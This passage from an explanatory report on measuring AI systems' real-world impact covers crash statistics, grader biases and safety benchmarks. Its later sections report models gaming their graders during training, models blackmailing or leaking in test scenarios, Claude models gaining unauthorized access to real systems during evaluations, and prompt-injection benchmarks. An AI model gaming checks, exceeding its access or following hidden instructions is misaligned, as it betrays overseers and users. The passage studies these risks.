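| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo raised the injury benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the result does not depend much on this choice. Hidden differences could explain the whole 82% reduction only if human drivers faced more than five times the risk on otherwise similar miles, while for FSD twice the risk would be enough.

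The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, reported its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies met this standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts that reduction between about 59% and 75%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the figure Waymo itself reports.

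The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), while Waymo reports a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix. The two analyses cover different crashes and years, so they don't contradict each other, but the discrepancy makes the figures for single cities harder to rely on.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo itself says no perfect comparison with human drivers is available. Crash rates also omit harms such as stalled robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles, which the senators want companies to report. A rate per mile doesn't measure the overall effect on a city. If robotaxis drive extra miles between passengers, or replace bus trips, they prevent fewer crashes than the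 rate suggests.

### Resolution rates and code shares

Companies that use AI assistants publish similar statistics, usually with much less detail about the cases. A common one in customer support is the resolution rate, the share of requests that the assistant settles without passing them to a person. Several decisions affect which requests it gets. Customers choose between the chat window and the phone, a rule or another model may send complaints straight to staff, and the assistant may hand over a conversation that is going badly.

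Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests and sends the 600 simplest to its assistant. The assistant passes 100 of them to staff and marks 450 of the other 500 as resolved. The company could report any of three resolution rates:

- 90% of the requests that the assistant kept;
- 75% of the requests it received;
- 45% of all requests.

All three are correct, but the company could raise the first two without improving the assistant by sending it fewer hard requests. None measures how the assistant affects the staff's workload. If 50 of the 450 customers gave up and wrote again the next week, and another 150 would otherwise have found the answer on a help page, the assistant saved the staff 250 requests, or 25% of the total.

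Routing also leaves the human staff with the harder requests, so their resolution rate may fall and their time per request may rise even though they work as well as before. A manager who then compares the assistant with the staff will overrate the assistant, much as Tesla's figures may make FSD look better than it is if drivers take over in bad conditions.

The share of a company's code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to impact. Programmers decide which parts to delegate, and many of them could have written those parts themselves. Suppose a team used to write 10,000 lines a month. With AI it produces 12,000, of which the AI writes 9,600. The AI's share is 80%, but output has risen by only 20%, and by less if the AI uses more lines to do the same job. The share can also understate the AI's impact, since an AI that finds a serious bug may fix it with a single line.

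### Success rates in usage logs

Usage logs record which model handled each task and often whether the user was satisfied or the code passed its tests. These logs are plentiful and easy to collect, but ranking models by their logged success rates can be misleading because users or software often choose which model gets each task. For example, if users send most hard tasks to the stronger model, it can have a lower success rate than the weaker one.

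| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80% |
| Strong model | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 67% |

The strong model does better on both kinds of task but has the lower overall rate. If the logs record difficulty, an analyst can compare the columns. But logs often omit other things that matter, such as how well a programmer knows the code or whether a reader likes short answers. A reader who prefers short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and also rate it higher.

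Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose a way to correct for this with a small experiment that randomizes which model answers. To get more out of the small sample, they combine it with reruns of the models in three steps:

1. Use the experiment to estimate r(x, m), the average score that users give output m in response to request x.
2. Run every model on stored requests and record the outputs.
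3. Estimate the score of each output with r, then average the scores for each model.

In symbols, the value of model a on request x is

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers each model's true value no matter how biased the logs are. The proof does not depend on the logs, but they can make the estimates more precise.

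The main assumption is that a user affects a model's output only through the recorded request. That is reasonable for a single answer, but in a long conversation a skilled user steers the model toward better outputs, and the method no longer works. The stored requests must also resemble the ones in the experiment.

The researchers tested several versions on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. An AI judge scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated the logs and experiments using four types of reader with different tastes. When they used 200 randomized results alone to recommend a model for each article, the recommended model scored on average about 0.012 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was about the same with 20,000 log entries alone, so in this test one randomized result was worth roughly 100 log entries.

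Combining the two sources helped most in estimating each model's average score. The typical error was 0.048 with logs alone and 0.084 with the experiment alone. Using the logs to learn which features of a summary matter, and the experiment to learn how users score them, reduced the error to 0.020. But this method was the worst at recommending models for particular articles, and a method that pooled both kinds of data was the best. Because the choices were simulated, the test cannot measure how biased real logs are.

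### Checking a deployment statistic

Crash counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, the most in any month so far. But early in 2026, people were driving nearly 30% more miles per day with FSD than a few months before, so the record does not by itself mean that driving with it became more dangerous. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only driverless-taxi company that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

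If the mileage is missing, a researcher can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for several companies. For example, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 55% of the airbag crashes expected from human drivers on Waymo's routes, but only 15% of Waymo's own airbag crashes. This comparison shows where a system does relatively well, but not whether it crashes less overall.

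An evaluator should next find out who chose the cases and what they knew at the time. A driver who can see fog ahead, or a programmer who knows that a task is tricky, has information that the records probably lack. The developers in METR's trial had the same kind of information when they kept certain tasks out of it. A raw success rate is less trustworthy the more the person choosing knew about the likely result.

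The next step is to compare similar cases, using facts recorded before the AI started work. For support requests, these could include the topic, the customer's history and the length of the first message, but not the number of messages exchanged, which the assistant can affect. Evaluators should also check how much the gap shrinks. Adjusting for four broad types of road reduced FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to 2.0, so it would be rash to assume that weather and traffic make no difference.

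Finally, a company with 100,000 support requests a week could set aside 5% of them and randomly assign each one to the assistant or a person. That gives 5,000 cases, more than the 3,140 needed to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in resolution rates. If the company excludes requests where a wrong answer could be dangerous, the result will not apply to those requests.

Tesla could run such a trial by giving FSD free for a while to randomly chosen owners who don't have it. Suppose they used it for 30% of their miles and it halved the risk on those miles. Their overall rate of major collisions would fall from about 0.5 to 0.425 per million miles, and the trial would need about 1.3 billion miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Tesla says people drive its cars manually for over 30 billion miles a year in the United States, so a trial with a third of the fleet would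 take about three months. Researchers would count every major collision in both groups, whether or not FSD was on, so the results would not depend on when drivers used it or on the five-second rule.

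## Grader scores

The quality of an essay or a medical answer is harder to measure than the number of crashes, so evaluators rely on a grader, a person, rule or model that turns an AI system's output into a score. Even a perfect grader would measure the outcome rather than the impact. Real graders also make mistakes, and if they make different mistakes about each of two systems, a comparison of the systems becomes misleading.

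### People, rules and AI judges

Human voters can weigh anything they care about, including tone and clarity, but they may not check the facts. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared the AI answers. Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

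Fixed rules, such as answer keys and automatic tests for code, are cheap and consistent, but they check only what their designers thought of. A program can pass by handling only the inputs in the test, and a model can score well on a safety test by always giving the same answer if that answer is nearly always correct.

An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer, often with a list of criteria called a rubric, and passes it, scores it or prefers it to another. It can grade open-ended work for far less than experts cost. Its raw pass rate depends on two kinds of error:

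pass rate = share of good answers × chance of passing a good one + share of bad answers × chance of passing a bad one.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of a system's answers are good, its pass rate is 60%. Raising the share of good answers to 60% would lift the pass rate to 66%. If the bad answers instead became convincing enough for the judge to pass half of them, the pass rate would rise more, to 70%, with no increase in good answers.

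### Longer answers

AI judges often choose the longer of two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested this with four judges, which compared four models' summaries of 200 news articles. Each judge made 2,400 comparisons, covering every pair of models in both orders. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

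A judge may prefer a longer summary because of its length or because it is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing ordinary answers with padded versions, which are longer but no better, and with truncated versions, which are missing content. Three judges tended to prefer the padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavored them. All four usually rated the truncated answers worse. So some judges reward length itself, but they can also distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones.

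People may like long answers too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI judges with human researchers on the same pairs of answers to scientific questions. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rose when its length advantage increased by one standard deviation, holding citations and some other features constant.

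| Grader | SciArena (12,249 pairs) | ResearchQA (169 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork | 0.0 | no clear effect |

Three of the judges favored longer answers on SciArena and the researchers did not, but on ResearchQA the researchers favored longer answers more than any judge did. A judge's preference for longer answers is therefore not enough to show bias, and a length correction fitted to one set of answers could make the scores on another set worse. The ResearchQA result is weaker evidence because all 169 pairs came from the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may reflect other differences between those models.

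When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence their decisions on SciArena, only 1% to 3% of the decisions changed.

### Judges and their own model families

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to tell these apart. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and then graded one another's work. Three trained people also scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The researchers fitted a regression of the form

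judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + own-answer bonus + same-family bonus.

It also allowed for differences between the qualities being scored. The own-answer bonus is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer that people rated equally good.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and judges from both families favored other models in their own family. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could differ by only 0.02, about the size of the bias.

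All three human raters agreed in 81% of cases, but their average is an imperfect control. If a strong model's answers were better in ways the raters missed, the regression would count some of that quality as favoritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found similar biases when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges from other model families, which makes it less likely that missed quality explains the result.

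Newer results are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that can read images, reports that every judge favored its own outputs. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge also favored the related model, though coin tosses would produce at least nine about 7% of the time. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested three leading models that also served as judges and found no strong pattern of favoritism. Evaluators therefore need to check for favoritism with the particular judge and task they are using. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a review of this research, stresses that such checks need to account for output quality.

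### Style control

Some leaderboards use style control to remove the influence of presentation from human votes. This adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = A's rating − B's rating + γ₁ × difference in bold text + γ₂ × difference in headers + …

Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. The adjusted rating excludes the part of each win attributed to style.

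Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. They analyzed 137,113 votes on 116 models and adjusted for bold text, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The adjustment would lower the rating of a model that always had this advantage by about 30 points.

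The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.985 with the raw ones, but some models changed rank substantially. Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. On the live site in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control, the site's own adjustment for length and formatting, and 1st with it.

The change in a model's rating under style control had a correlation of −0.98 with the model's average use of formatting. Style control subtracts points roughly in proportion to formatting, so the correlation would be nearly the same whether voters were fooled by the formatting or were right to prefer heavily formatted answers. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that heavy formatting inflated some ratings.

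Some evidence supports the view that style control removes a bias. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7% higher odds after a longer conversation. Voters may rely on appearance when they know little else about a model. However, people chose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups of votes could differ in other ways.

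Style control may also remove real quality. Bold text can point a reader to the main conclusion, and headers can make a long answer easier to use. Even among one model's answers, the heavily formatted ones may be more thorough. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and several measures of language to the regression, the estimate for bold text fell from 20% to 11% on the same votes. Part of the first estimate evidently reflected those other features, and the remaining 11% may partly reflect features that nobody measured, such as correctness.

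Adjusting the rankings for formatting slightly lowered their agreement with each of seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes, but each change was small enough to be chance. Across 38 models, the correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. These benchmarks test whether models can solve problems, so they could hardly show whether a clear layout helps a reader.

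Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of otherwise identical answers. This would show whether formatting itself wins votes. To find out whether voters are wrong to reward it, researchers would also need to test how well readers understood each version, or how quickly they found what they needed.

If layout does help readers, style control is over-adjustment, like penalizing a training center for the certificates its trainees earned there. Until that is known, which ranking is better depends on the use. A company whose product reads answers aloud gets no benefit from bold text, so it has reason to prefer the adjusted ranking. Someone reading the answers in a chat window should look at both rankings, and Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish both.

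The adjustment does not always matter much. In *MedArena*, the answers clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had almost no association with winning once the analysis included bold text, lists and other features, and the adjusted ratings correlated at 0.96 with the raw ones.

### Choosing and training outputs to please a grader

A grader's errors matter more when developers use its scores to choose outputs or train models. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will tend to be good, but the grader will also tend to overrate it.

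This error resembles the winner's curse on leaderboards, but the winner's curse comes from luck and shrinks with new votes. A grader that scores long answers too high will do the same on new questions, so retesting the winner with the same grader does not remove the error.

Training can push outputs much further toward whatever the grader scores highly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a model trained on medical questions with rubric scores as its reward, and measures true quality with a separate "gold" score. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising, to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240, despite its higher reward.

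The same thing can happen when an automatic process revises an AI agent's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one such process that learned to copy the judge's wording, because this raised the score more easily than making the work more precise. On 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the evaluation gave a pass rate of 100%, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that such studies use different tasks and graders, so they show a common mechanism but don't establish a general rule for how fast quality declines.

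Researchers can check how much of a gain is real by using a second measure that was not used in training. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to advise businesses on raising gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each recommendation against ten quality criteria, such as whether it cited a specific number and mentioned the main risk, and this score was the reward. Harmful advice received a score of zero.

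The researchers then built a check from business records. Another AI model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions, and a statistical model estimated how profit growth had differed for businesses that took that action, adjusting for their recorded finances. The table shows each model's average on both measures.

| Model | Judge's score (out of 10) | Estimated effect on profit growth |
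|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 9.51 | 0.0228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 |
| Qwen, before training | 8.46 | 0.0170 |

Training raised both the judge's score and the score based on business records, so the first gain probably did not come only from tailoring answers to the judge. But the untrained Qwen ranked last on the judge's score and ahead of every commercial model on the business-records score. Ben Shoham and colleagues think the rubric rewards well-written advice, whereas the business-records score depends only on which action the advice recommends.

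The second measure may be biased because businesses choose their own actions. Those that raised prices, for example, may have had better prospects in ways the records don't capture. The measure also ignores how well the details of the advice fit a particular business, and nobody in the study followed the advice. Its agreement with the judge about training is useful because the two measures probably have different errors, but it doesn't show how much profit the advice would add.

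### Correcting a judge with expert labels

An evaluator can try to build a better judge. Wahi spent six rounds adjusting a judge of code quality against expert ratings of 54 repositories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the experts from the initial 46.3% to 51.9%, a gain of only three repositories.

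Another approach is to estimate the judge's average error from a small set of expert labels and correct for it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies a method of this kind to search rankings. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge both grade another 500, chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 78% of these and the experts pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

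Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general formula for prediction-powered inference. Writing J for the judge's verdict and H for the experts', with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it is

corrected pass rate = average of J over the n unlabeled answers − average of (J − H) over the m labeled answers.

In the example, this is 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.70) = 0.72. An equivalent calculation adds 2 points to the experts' 70%, because the judge's verdicts suggest that the labeled answers were slightly worse than the rest.

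The standard error is

√(variance of J ÷ n + variance of (J − H) ÷ m).

Suppose that, among the 500 labeled answers, the judge passed 60 that the experts failed and failed 20 that they passed. The variance of J − H is then about 0.154, and the standard error is

√(0.16 ÷ 10,000 + 0.154 ÷ 500) = 1.8 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 68.5% to 75.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the labeled sample. Having the judge grade a million answers instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval, while 2,000 expert labels would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

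The expert labels alone would give 70% with a standard error of 2.0 points. It would take about 650 expert labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 150 more expert labels. If the judge had wrongly passed 100 answers and wrongly failed 60, its average error would still be 8 points, but the corrected estimate's standard error would be 2.5 points, higher than with the expert labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving less weight to a less accurate judge. In the original example, it would give the judge's 2-point adjustment a weight of about 0.63, for an estimate of 71.3% and a standard error of 1.7 points.

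These methods need labeled answers that resemble the rest. If the labels came from an older and harder set of questions, the judge's average error on that set could differ from its error on the rest. Lee and colleagues instead estimate how often the judge passes good and bad answers, then solve the pass-rate equation for the share of good ones. This works even if the labeled set has a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same, but the estimate is less precise. With the numbers above, it is 73.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

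### Correcting two systems separately

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the answers from each of two systems. It overrates the first by 8 points and the second by 2, perhaps because the first system's style inflates its scores. The true pass rates are 72% and 78%. An evaluator who labels only the first system's answers and subtracts 8 points from both scores will report a tie.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports larger errors in a test on questions with known answers. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

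| | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate corrections (PPI++) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen. The shared correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend, used the same judge error rates for both models and made the mistake worse. It divides the raw gap by the difference between the judge's chances of passing a correct answer and an incorrect one. That difference was only about 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so the correction multiplied a gap in the wrong direction by 2.6. For Gemma's answers the difference was 0.09, which means the judge could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

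Correcting each model's scores separately identified the better model in biology but still overstated its lead. In math, it correctly showed no clear difference. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

Separate corrections also require more labels. With 500 labels and a standard error of 1.8 points for each system, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the errors are independent, so a true lead of 3 points would often go undetected.

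Evaluators also need new labels after further training, because a model trained against a judge learns to exploit the judge's errors. In the medical example from *Rubric Dropout*, the gap between the rubric score and the gold score grew from 29 to 44 points. A developer who measured the gap early and kept subtracting 29 points would have overstated the final model's score by 15 points.

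## Safety interventions

Developers also use graders to measure safety, for example by counting how many harmful requests a model answers. After adding a safety intervention, such as safety training, an input filter or a usage rule, a developer usually reports this count for the finished system. The intervention's impact is the difference between that count and the count the same system would have had without the intervention.

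### The same model without its safeguard

Suppose a company's old model, with its safeguard, answers 8% of the harmful requests in a test. The company then releases a new model with a new safeguard, which together answer 2%, and announces that the safeguard has cut failures by three-quarters. But the new model answers 3% without the safeguard, so the safeguard accounts for only 1 percentage point of the 6-point drop.

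The other 5 points aren't an exact measure of the new model's effect either, because the old model's 8% was measured with a safeguard in place. To separate the effects, the company has to test each model with each safeguard. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered, using invented results.

| | No safeguard | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 8% | 5% |
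| New model | 3% | 2.5% | 2% |

The new safeguard prevents 7 percentage points of failures on the old model but only 1 point on the new model, which makes fewer mistakes. A company deciding whether the new model needs a safeguard at all should compare the 3% failure rate without one to the 2% rate with the new safeguard. If it would otherwise keep the old safeguard, it should compare 2.5% to 2%, because the new safeguard then prevents another half point of failures.

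There is no single correct way to divide the drop from 8% to 2% between the model and the safeguard. If the company changes the model first, the model accounts for 5.5 percentage points and the safeguard for 0.5. If it changes the safeguard first, each accounts for 3.

A filter is easy to test this way because the developer can switch it off. Safety training changes the model, so the developer needs a copy from before that training, or a second copy trained without it. Developers already run some tests without safeguards, which is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents during such evaluations, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. The incidents are evidence only about the models without safeguards. To learn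 what the safeguards would have prevented, Anthropic would have to repeat the tasks in a closed environment with the safeguards on.

Detecting small differences between low failure rates takes many test cases. Distinguishing 3% from 2% with separate samples takes about 3,800 harmful requests in each condition. Testing a filter that can only block answers takes far fewer, because the company can run the filter on answers it has already collected. If the model answers 30 of 1,000 harmful requests and the filter blocks 10 of those answers, the estimated impact is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8.

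The company also has to count the harmless requests that the safeguard refuses, since a system could prevent every harmful answer by refusing everything. Suppose the new model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the new safeguard prevents 10 harmful answers but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests. It then blocks 4,995 harmless requests, or about 500 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be reasonable if it keeps weapons instructions from someone who would use them, but probably not if it only prevents insults. To compare two filters fairly, an evaluator can set both to block the same share of harmless requests and then count how many harmful answers each prevents.

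### Safety scores and capability

Published safety scores rarely come with a version of the model that lacks the intervention. Researchers have instead asked whether the scores merely rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument and uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

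They built a capability score from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, in three steps:

1. Put each test's scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

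Among 26 chat models, this single number captured 71% of the variation in the test results. Scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues then correlated the models' capability ranks with their ranks on each safety benchmark. They repeated this using training computing power in place of capability, where they could find or estimate it.

Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge rates conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with computing power. For Chatbot Arena, both correlations were about 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that many safety benchmarks mostly track capability, and recommended reporting this correlation for new ones.

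The paper classes these two benchmarks as tests of alignment with human preferences. They measure how much people or AI judges like a model's answers, and people like competent answers, so the correlations are unsurprising. The correlations are a good reason not to present a higher Arena rating as a safety improvement, but they are little evidence about tests of whether a model helps with crimes.

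The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. Ren and colleagues used models ranging from tiny ones to some of the largest open ones of the time. If the models' capability had varied only a third as much, and nothing else had changed, a correlation of 0.79 would have fallen to about 0.39, which is below the 0.40 threshold they use for a low correlation. A benchmark could therefore correlate strongly with capability across all models but only weakly among the few that a buyer is considering.

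A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may be safer because it understands more of what could go wrong. The score would then accurately measure the outcome and help someone choose a model. The correlation matters when a developer credits a particular safety intervention for a higher score, because an ordinary improvement in the model might have raised it just as much. But the correlation can't settle whether the intervention worked, because a new training method could halve one model's failures on a benchmark that had closely followed capability across all earlier models.

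A low correlation isn't a sign of quality, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores assigned by coin toss would have no correlation with capability.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

More recently, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four benchmarks for AI agents by running them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as an email. In AgentHarm, an agent receives requests to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the results concern the other three benchmarks.

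R-Judge's main score turned out to reward a model that makes no judgment at all. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe, scored only 0.702. Under balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

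How closely R-Judge results correlated with capability also depended on the choice of score. Using the same answers, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, at 0.71, while the share of safe records that a model labeled safe correlated with it at only 0.16.

The benchmarks ranked models very differently. The table shows five of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

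| Model | Safe records cleared (R-Judge) | Hidden instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful tasks not completed (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models but cleared the fewest safe records. The benchmarks test different behaviors, so this disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a company that picked a model by one score could end up with one that does poorly on another. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. In their first seven models, AgentHarm and the R-Judge measure in the table seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but in all 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

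They then adjusted for capability, using the average of MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For each pair of measures, they removed the part of the models' ranks that the knowledge tests predicted, then correlated what remained. They compared the benchmarks with three outcomes: success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

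| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, safe records cleared | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak resistance is clearly different from zero after the adjustment, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This correlation is expected, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. With about 20 models, the study would have missed many moderate correlations, so the other results do not show whether the benchmarks predict anything beyond capability.

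The top row of the table complicates the argument in *Safetywashing*. Models with more knowledge were better at ordinary tasks but more likely to blackmail or leak. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, so the relationship may not be general. But these results give no sign that safety simply improves with capability.

Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by developer. Among seven developers with at least three models each, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaks and over half of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance. Something the developers do differently may matter a great deal. However, the analysis adjusts statistically for only one recorded trait, knowledge scores, and the knowledge tests may miss differences in how well the models work as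 agents.

AgentHarm's main score also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, a weakness that adjusting for knowledge may not remove. Suppose model P refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes the other 20%. Model Q refuses 10%, completes 20%, and tries the remaining 70% but fails. Ignoring partial credit, both score 0.80. If their successors refuse at the same rates but complete everything they attempt, P's successor still scores 0.80 and Q's scores 0.10.

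Llama 3.1 8B's high score on the benchmark may be partly due to limited ability, though Mistral Nemo, which did even worse on GPQA, scored only 0.35 on the benchmark. The benchmark's software already records refusals separately. Reporting them next to failed attempts would show how much of a model's safety comes from its limited ability.

### Low risk because of limited capability

The same distinction matters for judging the risk from a whole company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, assesses catastrophic risks from its models, including misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. On misalignment, Anthropic makes three separate claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic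 rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

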